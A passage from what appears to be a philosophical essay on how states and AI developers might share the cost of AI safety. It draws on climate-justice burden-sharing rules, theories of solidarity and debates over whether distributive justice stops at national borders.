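Shue, Caney and Page all think there are good reasons not to charge everyone equally. Shue's example of three incomes shows that charging everyone the same percentage can leave people in very unequal positions, and an equal sum would be even harder on the poor. He thinks equal respect for people is compatible with charging them different amounts, and may require it.

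### Dividing $10 billion

Suppose countries A and B and the rest of the world want to raise $10 billion for AI safety. The figures are invented, though A somewhat resembles the United States and B resembles China. A has 70 per cent of the world's frontier compute (the computing power developers use for the most capable models), 26 per cent of world income and 4 per cent of the population. B has 20 per cent of the compute and 17 per cent of both income and population.

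| Rule | A pays | B pays | The rest pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frontier compute | $7.0bn | $2.0bn | $1.0bn |
| By income | $2.6bn | $1.7bn | $5.7bn |
| By income above $7,500 a head | $5.9bn | $1.7bn | $2.4bn |
| By population | $0.4bn | $1.7bn | $7.9bn |

The table omits the benefit rule because nobody knows how to divide the gains from AI between those who build it and those who use it. B pays about the same under every rule, so the disagreement is mainly between A and everyone else.

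Dividing costs by compute is meant to make those who create the risk pay for it. This assumes that risk rises with computing power, which may be false. A careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size, and a company pays the same whether it uses its chips to test models for dangerous behaviour or to build stronger models. The rule also exempts rich countries that have no frontier developers but could easily contribute.

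Sharing by income makes the rest of the world pay more than half of the bill for a danger that comes mainly from companies in A and B. Supporters of ability to pay also object, because a simple division by income charges everyone the same percentage, which is the flat rate that Shue criticised. The third row therefore exempts the first $7,500 of income per head, which more than doubles A's share. The calculation assumes a world of 8 billion people with a total income of $100 trillion, and treats everyone in each place as earning the local average.

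The population rule charges everyone $1.25, rich or poor. That amount would not make anyone go hungry, but charging everyone the same becomes harder to justify as the total cost rises. Jones's calculations of spending for the United States averaged more than 8 per cent of national income. If the whole world spent 8 per cent and divided the cost equally, each person would owe $1,000 a year, which is more than the poorest people earn.

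Page would combine the rules. He would use ability to pay to excuse the poorest states, contribution to set the other states' shares, and benefit to adjust those shares. He suggests excusing 58 very poor states with 980 million inhabitants. Caney instead applies contribution first and then uses ability to pay for the Remainder. Page objects that Caney does not explain why contribution should come first.

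For AI, starting with contribution to the risk has a practical advantage, because a charge on dangerous activity also discourages that activity, unlike a charge on income. States and developers could then use ability to pay to divide costs that can't be traced to any developer's conduct, such as the cost of helping poor countries protect their hospitals from criminals who use AI.

### Where AI differs from carbon

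Climate negotiators are dividing the cost of damage that has already begun, whereas the worst harms people fear from AI are still only a risk. Page thinks the contribution rule, in its usual form, requires a harmful event that has a victim and can be traced to whoever caused it, so raising the risk of harm is not enough. On that view, a reckless developer owes nothing if no harm results, and if the harm is severe enough, there may be nobody left to collect the debt.

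The OECD's forward-looking principle fits AI better, because it allows developers to be charged for danger while they are creating it. Some of the old difficulties also disappear, because the companies that build frontier models still exist and cannot plead ignorance of a risk they describe to their own investors. But AI has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever releases it.

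McLaughlin (2024) notes in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* that theories of climate justice usually assume the world will hold warming to an acceptable limit. They focus on who should bear the cost of doing so, and therefore hardly address the possibility of human extinction. AI differs because there is no agreed limit on risk, so governments would have to decide how much to accept before they knew the total cost. In a thesis on climate burdens, McLaughlin also argues that ability to pay can serve as a proxy for historical responsibility. This proxy works badly for AI because some rich countries, such as Norway, have no frontier developer.

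The lack of a unit matters most when developers differ in how careful they are. Suppose two companies each own half of A's frontier compute, so each owes $3.5 billion of A's $7 billion. One has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other has a 20 per cent chance. If they paid in proportion to risk, the careful company would owe about $330 million and the careless one about $6.7 billion. That seems much fairer, and it would give the careless company a strong reason to improve, but it would also give both companies a reason to hide test results that made them look dangerous. A fund could more safely charge by compute and give discounts for precautions that an inspector can confirm, such as better protection for model weights.

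A country that gains from AI it did not build seems to owe a contribution under the benefit rule, but it can object if it bought the AI at its full cost. Shue made a similar argument when people in rich countries told him that poor countries had gained from Western medicines and technology. He replied that the poor countries had mostly paid for them.

The reply fails if the product is cheap because its maker skimped on safety. Suppose proper precautions would have raised what a country pays for AI services from $2 billion to $2.2 billion. The country has saved $200 million, while everyone the product endangers bears the added risk. Under the benefit rule, the country could reasonably be asked to contribute up to that amount.

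### Companies and their governments

Many experts think that developers and governments should both take the lead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. Experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 assessed each of the 24 risks.

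The experts scored how responsible seven kinds of actor are for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the survey grouped together, received 4 or 5 for most of them. People who are affected by AI but may not use it mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

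Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60 per cent of the experts chose the median score and at least 90 per cent came within one point of it. The high ratings for developers met this standard for most risks, especially those involving misuse or the safety of the AI systems themselves. Suppliers of computing power and data got comparatively low scores, which is a problem for sharing costs by compute if the rule charges the owner of the chips instead of the developer who rents them.

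The experts also estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For the risk from competitive racing, the average estimate was 16.6 per cent, but it fell to 7 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

These numbers reflect the opinions of people who may worry about AI more than their colleagues do, and 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America. The survey also asked who was responsible for addressing each risk, not who should pay. Its definition of responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a role in causing the harm, so a regulator could score highly because it has the power to stop a danger, even if it owes no money.

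The survey therefore does not settle whether A's government or A's companies owe the $7 billion. Page assigns climate burdens to states, reasoning that a state can answer for what people and firms do within its borders. Caney thinks duties fall on anyone who causes the harm or has the wealth to help, including companies, cities and individuals.

It makes sense to bill A's government, because it chose to let the companies build frontier models, taxes their profits, and can force them to contribute. But if the money comes from general taxation, a nurse in A helps pay for a danger that shareholders in other countries profit from. The government could instead guarantee the payment and recover it through a levy on its developers. Taxpayers would then lose money only if a developer failed to pay. The rules would also have to specify which government is responsible when a company based in A runs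 a model on chips in a third country, because otherwise each government could send the bill to the other.

One party can pay for a precaution while another carries it out. Page, for example, proposes that rich states pay for forest protection and that poorer states, where most of the forests are, do the protecting. This split is harder to apply fairly to AI, because the careless developer that a safety fund has most reason to help is also the one that ought to pay for its own safeguards. The fund could lend the developer the money, so that the work starts quickly and the developer still bears the cost.

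### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate law relies on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, set out in the United Nations climate convention, rather than on a single rule for dividing the burden. Under this principle, all states must act against climate change, but to different degrees, and developed countries should take the lead. Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, examines the contribution, ability and benefit rules as possible grounds for the principle and finds that they conflict more than the principle's supporters tend to suppose. For example, a poor country with a long history of heavy emissions would owe a great deal under the contribution rule but little or nothing under the ability rule.

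The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) proposed distinguishing between countries by their responsibility for emissions, their standard of living and their opportunity to reduce emissions. Opportunity adds to the four rules, since a country that can cut emissions cheaply would do more. In AI, the companies that build frontier models and the governments that can regulate those companies have nearly all of the opportunity to make the models safer.

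The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a report that recommends an overhauled version of the principle for climate change and AI, in response to unequal access to AI and the emissions from computing. That proposal concerns energy, so applying the principle to AI safety would go beyond it.

The case for taking that step is fairly strong. Every country has some part to play, if only by reporting accidents and keeping stolen models out of its data centres, while a few countries could pay most of the costs. Diplomats already know the principle, and its vagueness can help, because A could cite its wealth as the reason for paying more without admitting that its companies endanger anyone.

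The same vagueness could also let everyone avoid paying. B could point out that its average income is no higher than the world's, and A could reply that B is the second-largest builder of frontier AI. Climate negotiators have faced the same argument. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in 2006, but Caney still defended a lighter burden for China, noting that it was much poorer and emitted 4.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, against 19.3 in the United States. Poverty can still justify a smaller payment for AI safety, but measuring risk per person makes little sense because a country's population doesn't change how dangerous its models are.

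A more serious objection to letting some states do less is that other states cannot always make up for it. If one country emits an extra tonne of carbon, another can offset it by emitting a tonne less, but extra care in one country does not undo the release of an uncontrollable model in another. An agreement on AI could therefore vary what countries pay, but it should hold every frontier developer to the same safety standard. If a poor country could not afford to meet the standard, the others would have good reason to help it.

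### When some refuse to pay

Suppose the parties agree to share the $10 billion by compute, but B then refuses to pay its $2 billion. The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to make up for people who fail to do their part. He sees helping others as a shared project that requires no one to give up more than they would if everyone did what they should. On this view, it is unfair to make those who have paid their own share cover the defaulters' share too. A would therefore still owe $7 billion and the rest of the world $1 billion, and the fund would be $2 billion short.

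Peter Singer disagrees in *The Life You Can Save* (2009). He imagines ten adults finding ten drowning children. Each adult could save one child, but half of the adults walk away. Singer thinks an adult who has pulled out one child and could easily save another must go back into the water. In *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), Anja Karnein makes the related argument that rescuers should settle any unfairness among themselves and victims should not have to bear it. If A and the rest of the world covered B's share in proportion to their own shares, A would pay $8.75 billion and the others $1.25 billion.

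Singer's argument is convincing when the extra cost is small and the danger is great. Murphy's view is more attractive when the same party keeps defaulting, because B has no reason to pay if it knows A will always cover its share. The agreement could limit this problem by treating the extra payments as a loan to B and capping them at, say, 20 per cent of each party's original share. A would then pay at most $8.4 billion and the rest at most $1.2 billion, leaving the fund only $400 million short. A might pay more than it owes anyway, because it would also be protecting its own people. Murphy and Singer are mainly concerned with what people owe others, so their disagreement matters less when A has enough to gain for itself.

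Only some contributions can be replaced in this way. A can pay for research that B refused to fund, but it cannot slow down on behalf of a developer in B that refuses to slow down. Those who have kept the agreement would therefore do better to put pressure on B. For example, the scientists in Venice suggested making market access depend on compliance with global safety standards.

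## What solidarity is and whether cost-sharing depends on it

Under Roman law, several people could take on a debt *in solidum*, which made each of them liable for all of it. If one refused to pay, the creditor could collect that share from the others. Under this rule, A and the rest of the world would have owed the $2 billion that B refused to pay. French law kept the rule, and the word "solidarity" comes from it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023).

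In nineteenth-century France, the word "solidarity" took on a wider meaning. Markets and factories had weakened the ties of church, family and guild, and writers were looking for something to replace them. Solidarity now usually means a readiness to bear costs for or with others because one shares a cause, condition or community with them. If states will share the cost of AI safety only when they feel this readiness, they may never pay, so it matters whether a good bargain could also persuade them to pay.

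### Four accounts

The sociologist Émile Durkheim described two kinds of solidarity in *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893). In simpler societies, where most people live and work alike, solidarity comes from likeness. People share the same beliefs and keep them alive by punishing offenders together. Durkheim called this mechanical solidarity. In industrial societies, people differ too much for that, but they depend on each other's work, as a baker depends on a miller. Durkheim called the resulting solidarity organic, because the organs of a body also differ and need each other.

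In *Solidarity*, Sangiovanni (2023) stresses that for Durkheim, solidarity requires people who depend on one another to recognise how much they owe to others' work and to accept sacrifices in return. A factory hand who repeats one movement all day without understanding its purpose loses sight of this, as does a worker who feels exploited. Durkheim thought the state was too remote to repair the damage, so he wanted employers and workers in each industry to form a joint body to regulate wages and conditions.

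A frontier developer in California depends on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. For Durkheim, such dependence can lead to solidarity but is not enough for it, since each party could also use its place in the supply chain to threaten the others. He also described a solidarity based on likeness, but this would leave out most of the world, because Americans and Chinese, for example, do not share one way of life.

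In *Political Solidarity*, the American philosopher Sally Scholz describes a kind of solidarity that unites people against injustice, oppression or tyranny and places moral duties on those who join. Natural disasters may create strong bonds, but in her view they do not create political solidarity. White supremacists cannot have it either, however loyal they are to each other, because nobody can have a duty to help an unjust cause. By this account, citizens who campaign together against a developer that endangers them without their consent could qualify, but governments that pool money to study an unforeseen technical fault probably could not.

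The political philosopher Sangiovanni treats solidarity as a way of acting together. It begins when people identify with one another because they share a role, a cause, a condition, a way of life or a set of experiences. He then sets four conditions, which the example of a burned-down village can illustrate.

1. Each villager intends to do their part in overcoming a serious adversity by pursuing some nearer goal together. Here the adversity is the loss of their homes, and the goal is to rebuild them.
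2. Each is committed to that work and to not bypassing the others' will, for example by deceiving or coercing them. Commitment includes a readiness to set narrow self-interest aside.
3. Each is committed to sharing the others' fate where it bears on the task. A villager whose own roof is finished keeps working on the next house.
4. Each trusts the others to do all of this, and would feel let down, rather than merely mistaken, if somebody walked away.

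These conditions rule out much ordinary cooperation. After a train crash, passengers may hurry to the exits and take care not to trip each other, but they are not acting together, because nobody's escape depends on anyone else's. They would be acting together if each meant to help get everyone out. For solidarity, they must also be prepared to run serious risks for each other. Sangiovanni does not require the cause to be good, so mafiosi who would sacrifice themselves for each other meet the commitment condition, while thieves who cooperate only for their own gain do not.

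He thinks people with different final aims can act in solidarity if they share a nearer goal and do not undermine each other, so the United States and China would not have to agree about politics. But he excludes fishermen who all want to stop the poisoning of their lake but don't try to coordinate, because each is still making money from it. Developers who call for a joint slowdown but keep racing are in much the same position.

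Avery Kolers, a philosopher at the University of Louisville, thinks a single person can act in solidarity alone. In *A Moral Theory of Solidarity* (2016), he describes solidarity as taking a group's side and adopting whatever goals the group sets. A straight person who supports same-sex marriage in solidarity does so because gay people treat it as important, whatever that person thinks of marriage. In the main cases, the group has suffered an injustice, and its allies defer to it partly out of respect for what it has at stake.

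Kolers replies to Sangiovanni, in the same book, with an example from cricket in colonial Trinidad. Maple, a club for the brown-skinned middle class, did not want darker players. Wilton St. Hill was light enough to join but refused because the club would not have wanted his brothers. He took no part in a joint action, and he did not need to identify with darker Trinidadians beforehand, because he identified with them by refusing.

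On Kolers's account, anyone who helps on their own terms is not acting in solidarity. This is a useful warning to rich countries that design safety programmes for poor ones, but deferring to them is risky when the question is technical. If a group of poorer states asked for unrestricted copies of frontier models as a matter of justice, an ally who deferred completely would hand them over, even if that put those states in more danger.

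### Charity, justice, reciprocity and alliance

At the London Marathon in 2017, a runner gave up his hopes of a good finishing time to help an exhausted competitor across the line. Sangiovanni counts this as solidarity because the two shared a cause and one took on the other's bad luck as his own. If a spectator had done the same, Sangiovanni would call it charity. Charity goes in one direction, from someone who has more to someone who needs it, and the giver can stay apart from the recipient's struggle. Some philosophers, including Kolers, accept that solidarity can also go in one direction. For Kolers, it differs from charity because the recipient decides what help is needed.

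Justice does not depend on fellow feeling. B can owe its $2 billion to people it dislikes, and paying fulfills that duty whatever B's motive. Solidarity may also require more than justice does. A firm may be entitled to dismiss a well-off employee who has done poor work, but colleagues who remember that employee's loyalty in hard times have a reason to keep the employee on. *The solidum in solidarity* (Derpmann, 2021) places solidarity between friendship, which is narrower, and justice, which extends to everyone.

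Reciprocity means returning what one has received. Léon Bourgeois, prime minister of France in 1895 and 1896, built his theory of solidarity on something close to it. He argued that everyone lives on the work of past generations and of their contemporaries, and so owes a debt to society. He calculated the debt by asking what terms people would have accepted if they had bargained as equals, and he wanted the state to collect it and spend it on schools and on insurance against sickness, unemployment and old age. The people who benefit may never have done anything for the person who pays. Under ordinary reciprocity, by contrast, a state sharing costs with others could stop contributing as soon as it had paid in more than it got back.

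An alliance of convenience lasts as long as each member gains from it. NATO's small members were better off in the alliance while the United States paid most of the cost, so their membership alone is no evidence of solidarity. A willingness to support the alliance even when doing so left them worse off would be better evidence.

### Three cases

Suppose 1,000 farmers each pay $500 a year into a fund that rebuilds any member's barn after a fire. A barn costs $100,000, so the fund can replace five a year. If each farmer joined only to protect their own barn, Sangiovanni would call this a self-interested bargain, not solidarity. Scholz would not call it solidarity either, because a fire is bad luck rather than an injustice, and neither would Kolers, because there is no wronged group to defer to. Bourgeois would be more willing to call it solidarity, because he wanted citizens to pay their debt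 through insurance.

Then eight barns burn down in one summer and the fund is $300,000 short. Under the contract, each victim must accept a smaller payment. The other farmers vote to pay an extra $300 each instead, although nothing obliges them to. The pool now looks like solidarity in Sangiovanni's sense, if they did it to stand by their neighbours rather than to keep the fund attractive in case their own barns burn. An outsider could not tell their motive from the accounts.

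Eight strangers rowing a lifeboat towards land, for example, each need the others to row, so self-interest can explain the rowing. If one of them breaks an arm, it explains much less well why the rest keep giving him water they may need themselves. If they do so because they have come to see all eight as being in this together, they meet Sangiovanni's conditions even without a shared language or history. They fit Durkheim's conditions less well, because they are not alike and have had no time to build a common morality. On Scholz's account, they would need to be opposing a wrong, such as a shipowner's decision to save money on lifeboats.

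Kolers argues that people in a joint struggle have to promise to share its burdens, but not its success, because if the struggle succeeds, everyone shares in the success automatically. The same applies to AI safety. People often say that humanity is in the same boat with AI, but a shared risk of catastrophe does not determine how states will divide the costs of preventing it.

Finally, suppose a rich state pays to secure a data centre in a poor one, because a thief could steal a powerful model there and use it anywhere. This is the weakest-link problem again. The payment is prudent, but it is not charity, because the rich state is buying its own safety. Sangiovanni would also deny that it is solidarity, because the rich state would stop paying if the model moved elsewhere. Kolers would ask who chose the project. If the poor state had wanted its hospitals protected first and the rich state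 had agreed, the payment would come closer to his idea of solidarity, especially if companies in the rich state had created the danger.

The data centre is equally secure whatever the donor's motive. The motive matters when the two countries' interests differ. A solution that protects only the rich state, such as cutting the poor one off from its networks, might be cheaper, and a donor that cares only about itself would choose it.

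### The argument from motivation

The argument that cost-sharing needs solidarity has three premises: safety has certain costs but uncertain benefits, self-interest alone won't lead states to pay enough, and no one can force them to pay. If all three are true, states need another motive to pay enough, and solidarity is the obvious candidate.

The first premise is largely correct. Suppose a $100 billion research package lowers the chance of an AI disaster over ten years from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would be almost as likely without the package (95 per cent) as with it (95.5 per cent), so a government that paid for it could never show voters that it had worked. Fire insurance is easier to sell because policyholders see the money when their house burns down. But states spend heavily on armies to deter attacks that they cannot prove would have happened, so an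 uncertain benefit does not always stop a selfish state from paying.

Solidarity does not remove uncertainty about the risk either. A government that sincerely thinks the risk is tiny sees no serious adversity to overcome, so on Sangiovanni's account it lacks the shared goal that solidarity requires. On Kolers's account, it might still join out of deference to those who are afraid, but a finance ministry would probably be reluctant to pay for that reason.

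In the invented example, self-interest was not enough to get the second $100 billion package funded, because the package was worth $200 billion to the world but less than $100 billion to any single state. That result holds only while states decide separately. If they all sign an agreement to share the price, with each promise conditional on the others, every signatory can gain, even if each cares only about itself.

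The small state is still a problem, because it would rather have its $10 billion of protection free than pay $5 billion for it. The others could threaten to abandon the package unless it joined, but the threat is hard to believe. Without the small state they would pay $100 billion and receive $190 billion, so they would go ahead anyway.

A better bargain adds a benefit that the members can withhold. Suppose they offer the small state access to frontier models, worth $7 billion to it, but only if it contributes. It then gains $12 billion after paying its share if it joins, against $10 billion if it stays out. The members must be willing to refuse access to an outsider that would have paid for it, so the arrangement costs them something too. But it brings in a free rider without appealing to solidarity.

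The premise about force needs a similar qualification. No world government can collect the money, but states can use trade to pressure each other, and each can tax its own citizens once it has agreed to pay. Force and solidarity are also more compatible than the argument implies. Sangiovanni accepts that people in solidarity may agree to penalties in advance, to reassure each other when the temptation to free ride is strong, but he excludes cases where someone is forced to join.

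Even if all three premises were true, the missing motive might not be solidarity. Governments might pay out of a sense of justice, to protect their reputation or because a recent accident had frightened them. But solidarity has two advantages over a bare sense of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that it helps people coordinate, and Viehoff (2025), in *What is the Point of Solidarity?*, argues that its distinctive role is to bring people's moral and personal reasons closer together. Someone who sees a cause as their own finds it less of a sacrifice to do what they ought to do anyway.

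No treaty can order solidarity. Sangiovanni holds that if people do not already identify with each other, others can put very little moral pressure on them to start. Solidarity can also do harm. The political theorist Judith Shklar distrusted ideologies of solidarity because cruel regimes had used them. A milder form of her worry applies to AI safety, where a movement that demanded unity against AI risk could silence experts who doubt the risk or who think a particular measure is useless.

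So bargains can largely sustain cost-sharing where the parties can measure each other's contributions and withhold something from those who don't contribute. They work less well when something happens that the parties did not foresee. If a financial crisis stops one member from paying, or a new danger threatens only two of the members, the agreement depends on whether the rest will do more than they agreed to, as the farmers did. Solidarity would also make agreements cheaper if states that trusted each other needed fewer inspectors. In Gan's model of a pause, cheaper monitoring let the agreement last longer. But trust in Sangiovanni's sense does not require believing that others will keep their word, and a state that trusted a rival in this way could lose badly if the rival cheated.

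### Whether solidarity needs a nation

Durkheim expected people to accept sacrifices for those they depend on, and by the end of the nineteenth century he saw the division of labour becoming international. The British political theorist David Miller doubts that dependence creates enough trust. In *On Nationality* (1995), he argues that people will pay for strangers' pensions and hospitals only if they trust those strangers to do the same for them. In a large society, he argues, a shared nationality makes this trust possible because co-nationals see themselves as members of one community with a past and a future.

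If Miller is right, a worldwide scheme lacks the support that welfare states rely on, because there is no world nation. This worry is most serious for redistribution. A state that helps pay for a laboratory for its own protection needs to trust strangers less than a taxpayer who funds their pensions does. Critics also object that national unity often rests on a false picture of the nation's history. Miller replies that national myths can do good without being true, which concedes much of the critics' point.

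Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, draws the opposite lesson from history. In *The Postnational Constellation* (2001), he points out that nations were constructed. Peasants who had been loyal to a village or a prince learned, over several generations, to see people they would never meet as fellow citizens. In his view, common laws, elections and public debate can create solidarity among strangers, and can do so across national borders. He had the European Union in mind. In an earlier article, *Solidarity as Joint Action* (2015), Sangiovanni similarly questions whether a shared identity is either necessary or sufficient for the solidarity behind a welfare state.

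Habermas's reply is historically sound, but the process it describes is slow. Schools, armies and courts that could compel people helped to build national feeling, and somebody had to pay for those institutions before that feeling existed. States that want to share the cost of AI safety in the next few years would have to start with a bargain and hope that habits of solidarity develop from it.

Researchers have tested parts of this dispute by asking whether diversity weakens support for welfare states. In *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe* (2004), Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser attributed about half of the gap in redistribution between the United States and Europe to America's greater racial diversity. Keith Banting and Will Kymlicka's *Multiculturalism and the Welfare State* (2006) compared policies instead, and found no general tendency for countries that recognised and supported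 minority cultures to weaken their welfare states.

Their later work with colleagues complicates both accounts. *National Identity and Support for the Welfare State* (2010) found that a strong national identity raised support for the welfare state among well-off Canadians, but the effect was narrower than Miller's theory suggests. Identity seemed to help mainly where people saw a programme as part of that identity, as many Canadians see public health care. *Migration and Welfare State Spending* (2016) found that social spending grew more slowly in countries where immigration rose faster.

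In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues published an experiment that helps show how far to trust any single result. They gave 73 teams of researchers the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. More than half of the teams' estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the rest included both negative and positive effects. Shared nationality probably helps some welfare programmes in some countries, but the evidence is too weak to show that cost-sharing is impossible without it. All of these studies also concern people who live under one government and have to pay its taxes. Whether strong duties to share wealth stop at the border is a separate, moral question.

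Solidarity within a group can also leave outsiders worse off. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler compared special ties to tax shelters, because they may let people who already benefit from belonging to a group owe less to everyone else. A close alliance of rich states could pay generously for each other's AI defences and treat that as a reason to do less for Kenya. The usual reply is that such ties do not cancel duties of justice to outsiders.

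### Whether a shared threat can create it

Sangiovanni suggests that people everywhere could identify with one another because climate change threatens them all. He says solidarity requires adversity but not an enemy. People could also identify with one another because of the risk from AI, and perhaps because they share a profession, since employees of rival AI companies have already signed a joint appeal.

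Studies of emergencies give this idea some support. In *Everyone for Themselves?* (2009), John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher interviewed 21 survivors of 11 mass emergencies. Many described strangers helping each other, and those who had felt most united with the crowd reported more help and a stronger sense of common fate. Because the sample was small and the survivors were recalling events long afterwards, the study cannot show whether the feeling of unity led to the help or the other way round.

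War has a longer-lasting effect on cooperation, but a less welcome one. Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed research from several countries in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016) and found that people who had lived through violence tended afterwards to cooperate more and join more local groups. Their extra generosity often went to members of their own community and did not reliably extend to outsiders.

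The Covid-19 pandemic threatened every country at once, so it is a closer comparison with AI. In *Solidarity and Fairness in Times of Crisis* (2021), Alexander Cappelen and colleagues tested its effect on the values of a large sample of Americans early in the pandemic. They reminded some people of the pandemic before questioning them. Those people became more willing to put society's problems ahead of their own, but also more accepting of inequalities that come from luck. Someone with these views might support a national effort but see no reason to compensate the people the crisis hit hardest. The experiment measured answers to questions on one occasion, and people were presumably thinking of their own society.

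In each of these cases, the danger had already arrived. Survivors could see who was hurt, and most people felt the pandemic change their own lives. A fund for preventing an AI catastrophe has to raise its money before anything comparable happens, while people still argue about the danger. A serious accident might create the missing solidarity. But if Americans blamed a Chinese developer for the accident, or the Chinese blamed an American one, the studies of war suggest that each country would unite against the other.

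## Whether duties to share wealth and costs stop at national borders

A lack of solidarity between countries does not settle what they owe each other. Rich states tax their better-off citizens to help worse-off ones but send far less money abroad. Statists think this is broadly right because they believe strong duties of distributive justice, which concern how much each person should have, hold only among members of the same state. Cosmopolitans think such duties hold among all human beings.

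Much of the modern argument goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought they would accept inequality only if it benefited the worst-off group, a rule he called the difference principle. Suppose everyone earns $10,000 under one economic system, while under another doctors earn $50,000 and cleaners $15,000. The difference principle favours the second system, unless a third would pay the cleaners more. Rawls applied the principle only within a state. This limit troubled many readers because nobody deserves their country of birth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013).

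### Rawls's duty of assistance

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls repeated the thought experiment with representatives of whole peoples, who do not know how large or rich their own people is. He expected them to agree on eight principles, none of which resembles the difference principle. The eight include duties to keep treaties, honour human rights and stay out of other peoples' affairs. They also include a duty to help "burdened" societies, which lack the institutions, skills or resources to govern themselves decently.

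Rawls argued that a people needs enough to sustain just or decent institutions and has no claim of justice to more. He thought a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. In his view, a people that governs itself decently also makes its own decisions about saving, schooling and population, and making another people compensate it for the results would disrespect those decisions. He concluded that the duty to help ends once a society can govern itself decently, even if it is still poor. He compared this with the duty one generation owes the next, which requires saving enough for just institutions to last but doesn't require making descendants ever richer.

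Rawls imagined two societies that start out equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a quieter, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls saw no reason to tax it for the benefit of the second.

Charles Beitz had already challenged the division between domestic and international justice in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that trade and political ties had made the world a single scheme of cooperation, so people choosing principles of justice should not know their nationality either, and would choose the difference principle for the whole world. Brian Barry objected that trade alone does not create such a scheme, since prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons without becoming partners in a common enterprise.

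Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, defends the cosmopolitan view with an argument that depends on much less trade. Rawls's followers often argue that the difference principle applies to a society's main institutions, and therefore not to the world as a whole, which has no such institutions. Abizadeh replies that these institutions are a means of achieving justice, so people can demand justice before the institutions exist. A town without a fire brigade has a reason to start one, and its residents still have a claim to protection. Similarly, if people in different countries already deal with each other, the lack of institutions to keep those dealings fair is a reason to build some.

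This reply is convincing against anyone who relies only on the lack of world institutions, but it does not answer Rawls's point about self-government. Kok-Chor Tan attacks that point by noting that Rawls counts some undemocratic societies as decent. Their citizens may be poor because of decisions in which they had no say. The grandchildren in the pastoral society also had no say in the choice of a quiet life.

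### Coercion in the citizens' name

Thomas Nagel, a philosopher at New York University, argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that undeserved inequality is unjust only when it results from institutions that force people to obey and act in their name. A French citizen has to obey French tax law. Because parliament passes that law in her name, she also shares responsibility for its effects, so she is entitled to ask why she should accept a system that leaves her with less than others. No world body makes law in her name this way, so Nagel concluded that duties of socioeconomic justice do not hold between countries.

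Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, makes explicit Nagel's premise that an inequality can be unjust only if somebody is responsible for it. Suppose a million shoppers switch to a cheaper foreign factory and a town loses its only mill. No shopper did anything wrong, and the shoppers are not an organised group that could have decided otherwise. On this reasoning, the town's poverty is unjust only if the shoppers and the town share a state, because a state can change the rules and is responsible if it does not.

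Nagel thought people have a humanitarian duty to help foreigners who are starving or under attack. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that this duty is set by a threshold. It requires meeting basic needs, regardless of how much one person has compared with another.

Abizadeh finds Nagel's argument perverse, since it would let a government escape the demands of justice by ruling through naked force and never claiming to act for its subjects. Nagel had argued that even colonial rule acted in its subjects' name in a sense, because it expected them to uphold its laws and was meant to serve their interests. But if acting in subjects' name is a real condition, some rulers must fail to meet it, and the closer their rule comes to slavery, the less anyone could criticise it as unjust. Miklosi adds that even if injustice requires someone to be responsible, Nagel's own account of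 legitimate authority implies that standards of justice should apply to the system of states as a whole.

### Coercion and autonomy

*Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (Blake, 2001) also relies on coercion, but its argument does not depend on whether the state acts in anyone's name.

1. Everyone has a claim to autonomy, meaning some control over the course of their own life.
2. A state that coerces people takes options away from them, so it must either justify the coercion or stop.
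3. It cannot simply stop, because without enforceable law nobody could make plans.
4. Laws on property, contracts and tax largely determine who gets what. To justify them to the people who do worst, a state must care how much less those people have than others.
5. A state does not coerce foreigners in this way, so it owes them no such concern for equality.

Abizadeh rejects the last step because states use force against foreigners every day to keep them out. Blake answers that different forms of coercion need different justifications, and that people who want to join a state are not in the same position as its members. Abizadeh replies that the difference cannot be the effect on people's lives, since migrants sell all they own and risk death to cross a border. Nor can it be that states coerce their citizens through law and foreigners by decree, because a state could then owe foreigners less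 by mistreating them. Abizadeh adds that border controls, like property law, help determine who may work where and for how much.

David Miller denies that border controls coerce anyone, because he thinks coercion forces a person to do a particular thing, whereas a closed border removes one option and leaves others open. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) replies to Miller and maintains that foreigners have a right to take part in deciding how a state controls its borders. A reader can reject that conclusion and still accept that the fifth step is too simple.

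Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel add that international bodies coerce people too. A country can in theory leave the World Trade Organization, but it would lose so much trade that leaving is not a real option. Defenders of Blake can reply that the right response to coercion by a trade body is to end the coercion rather than to equalise incomes around the world.

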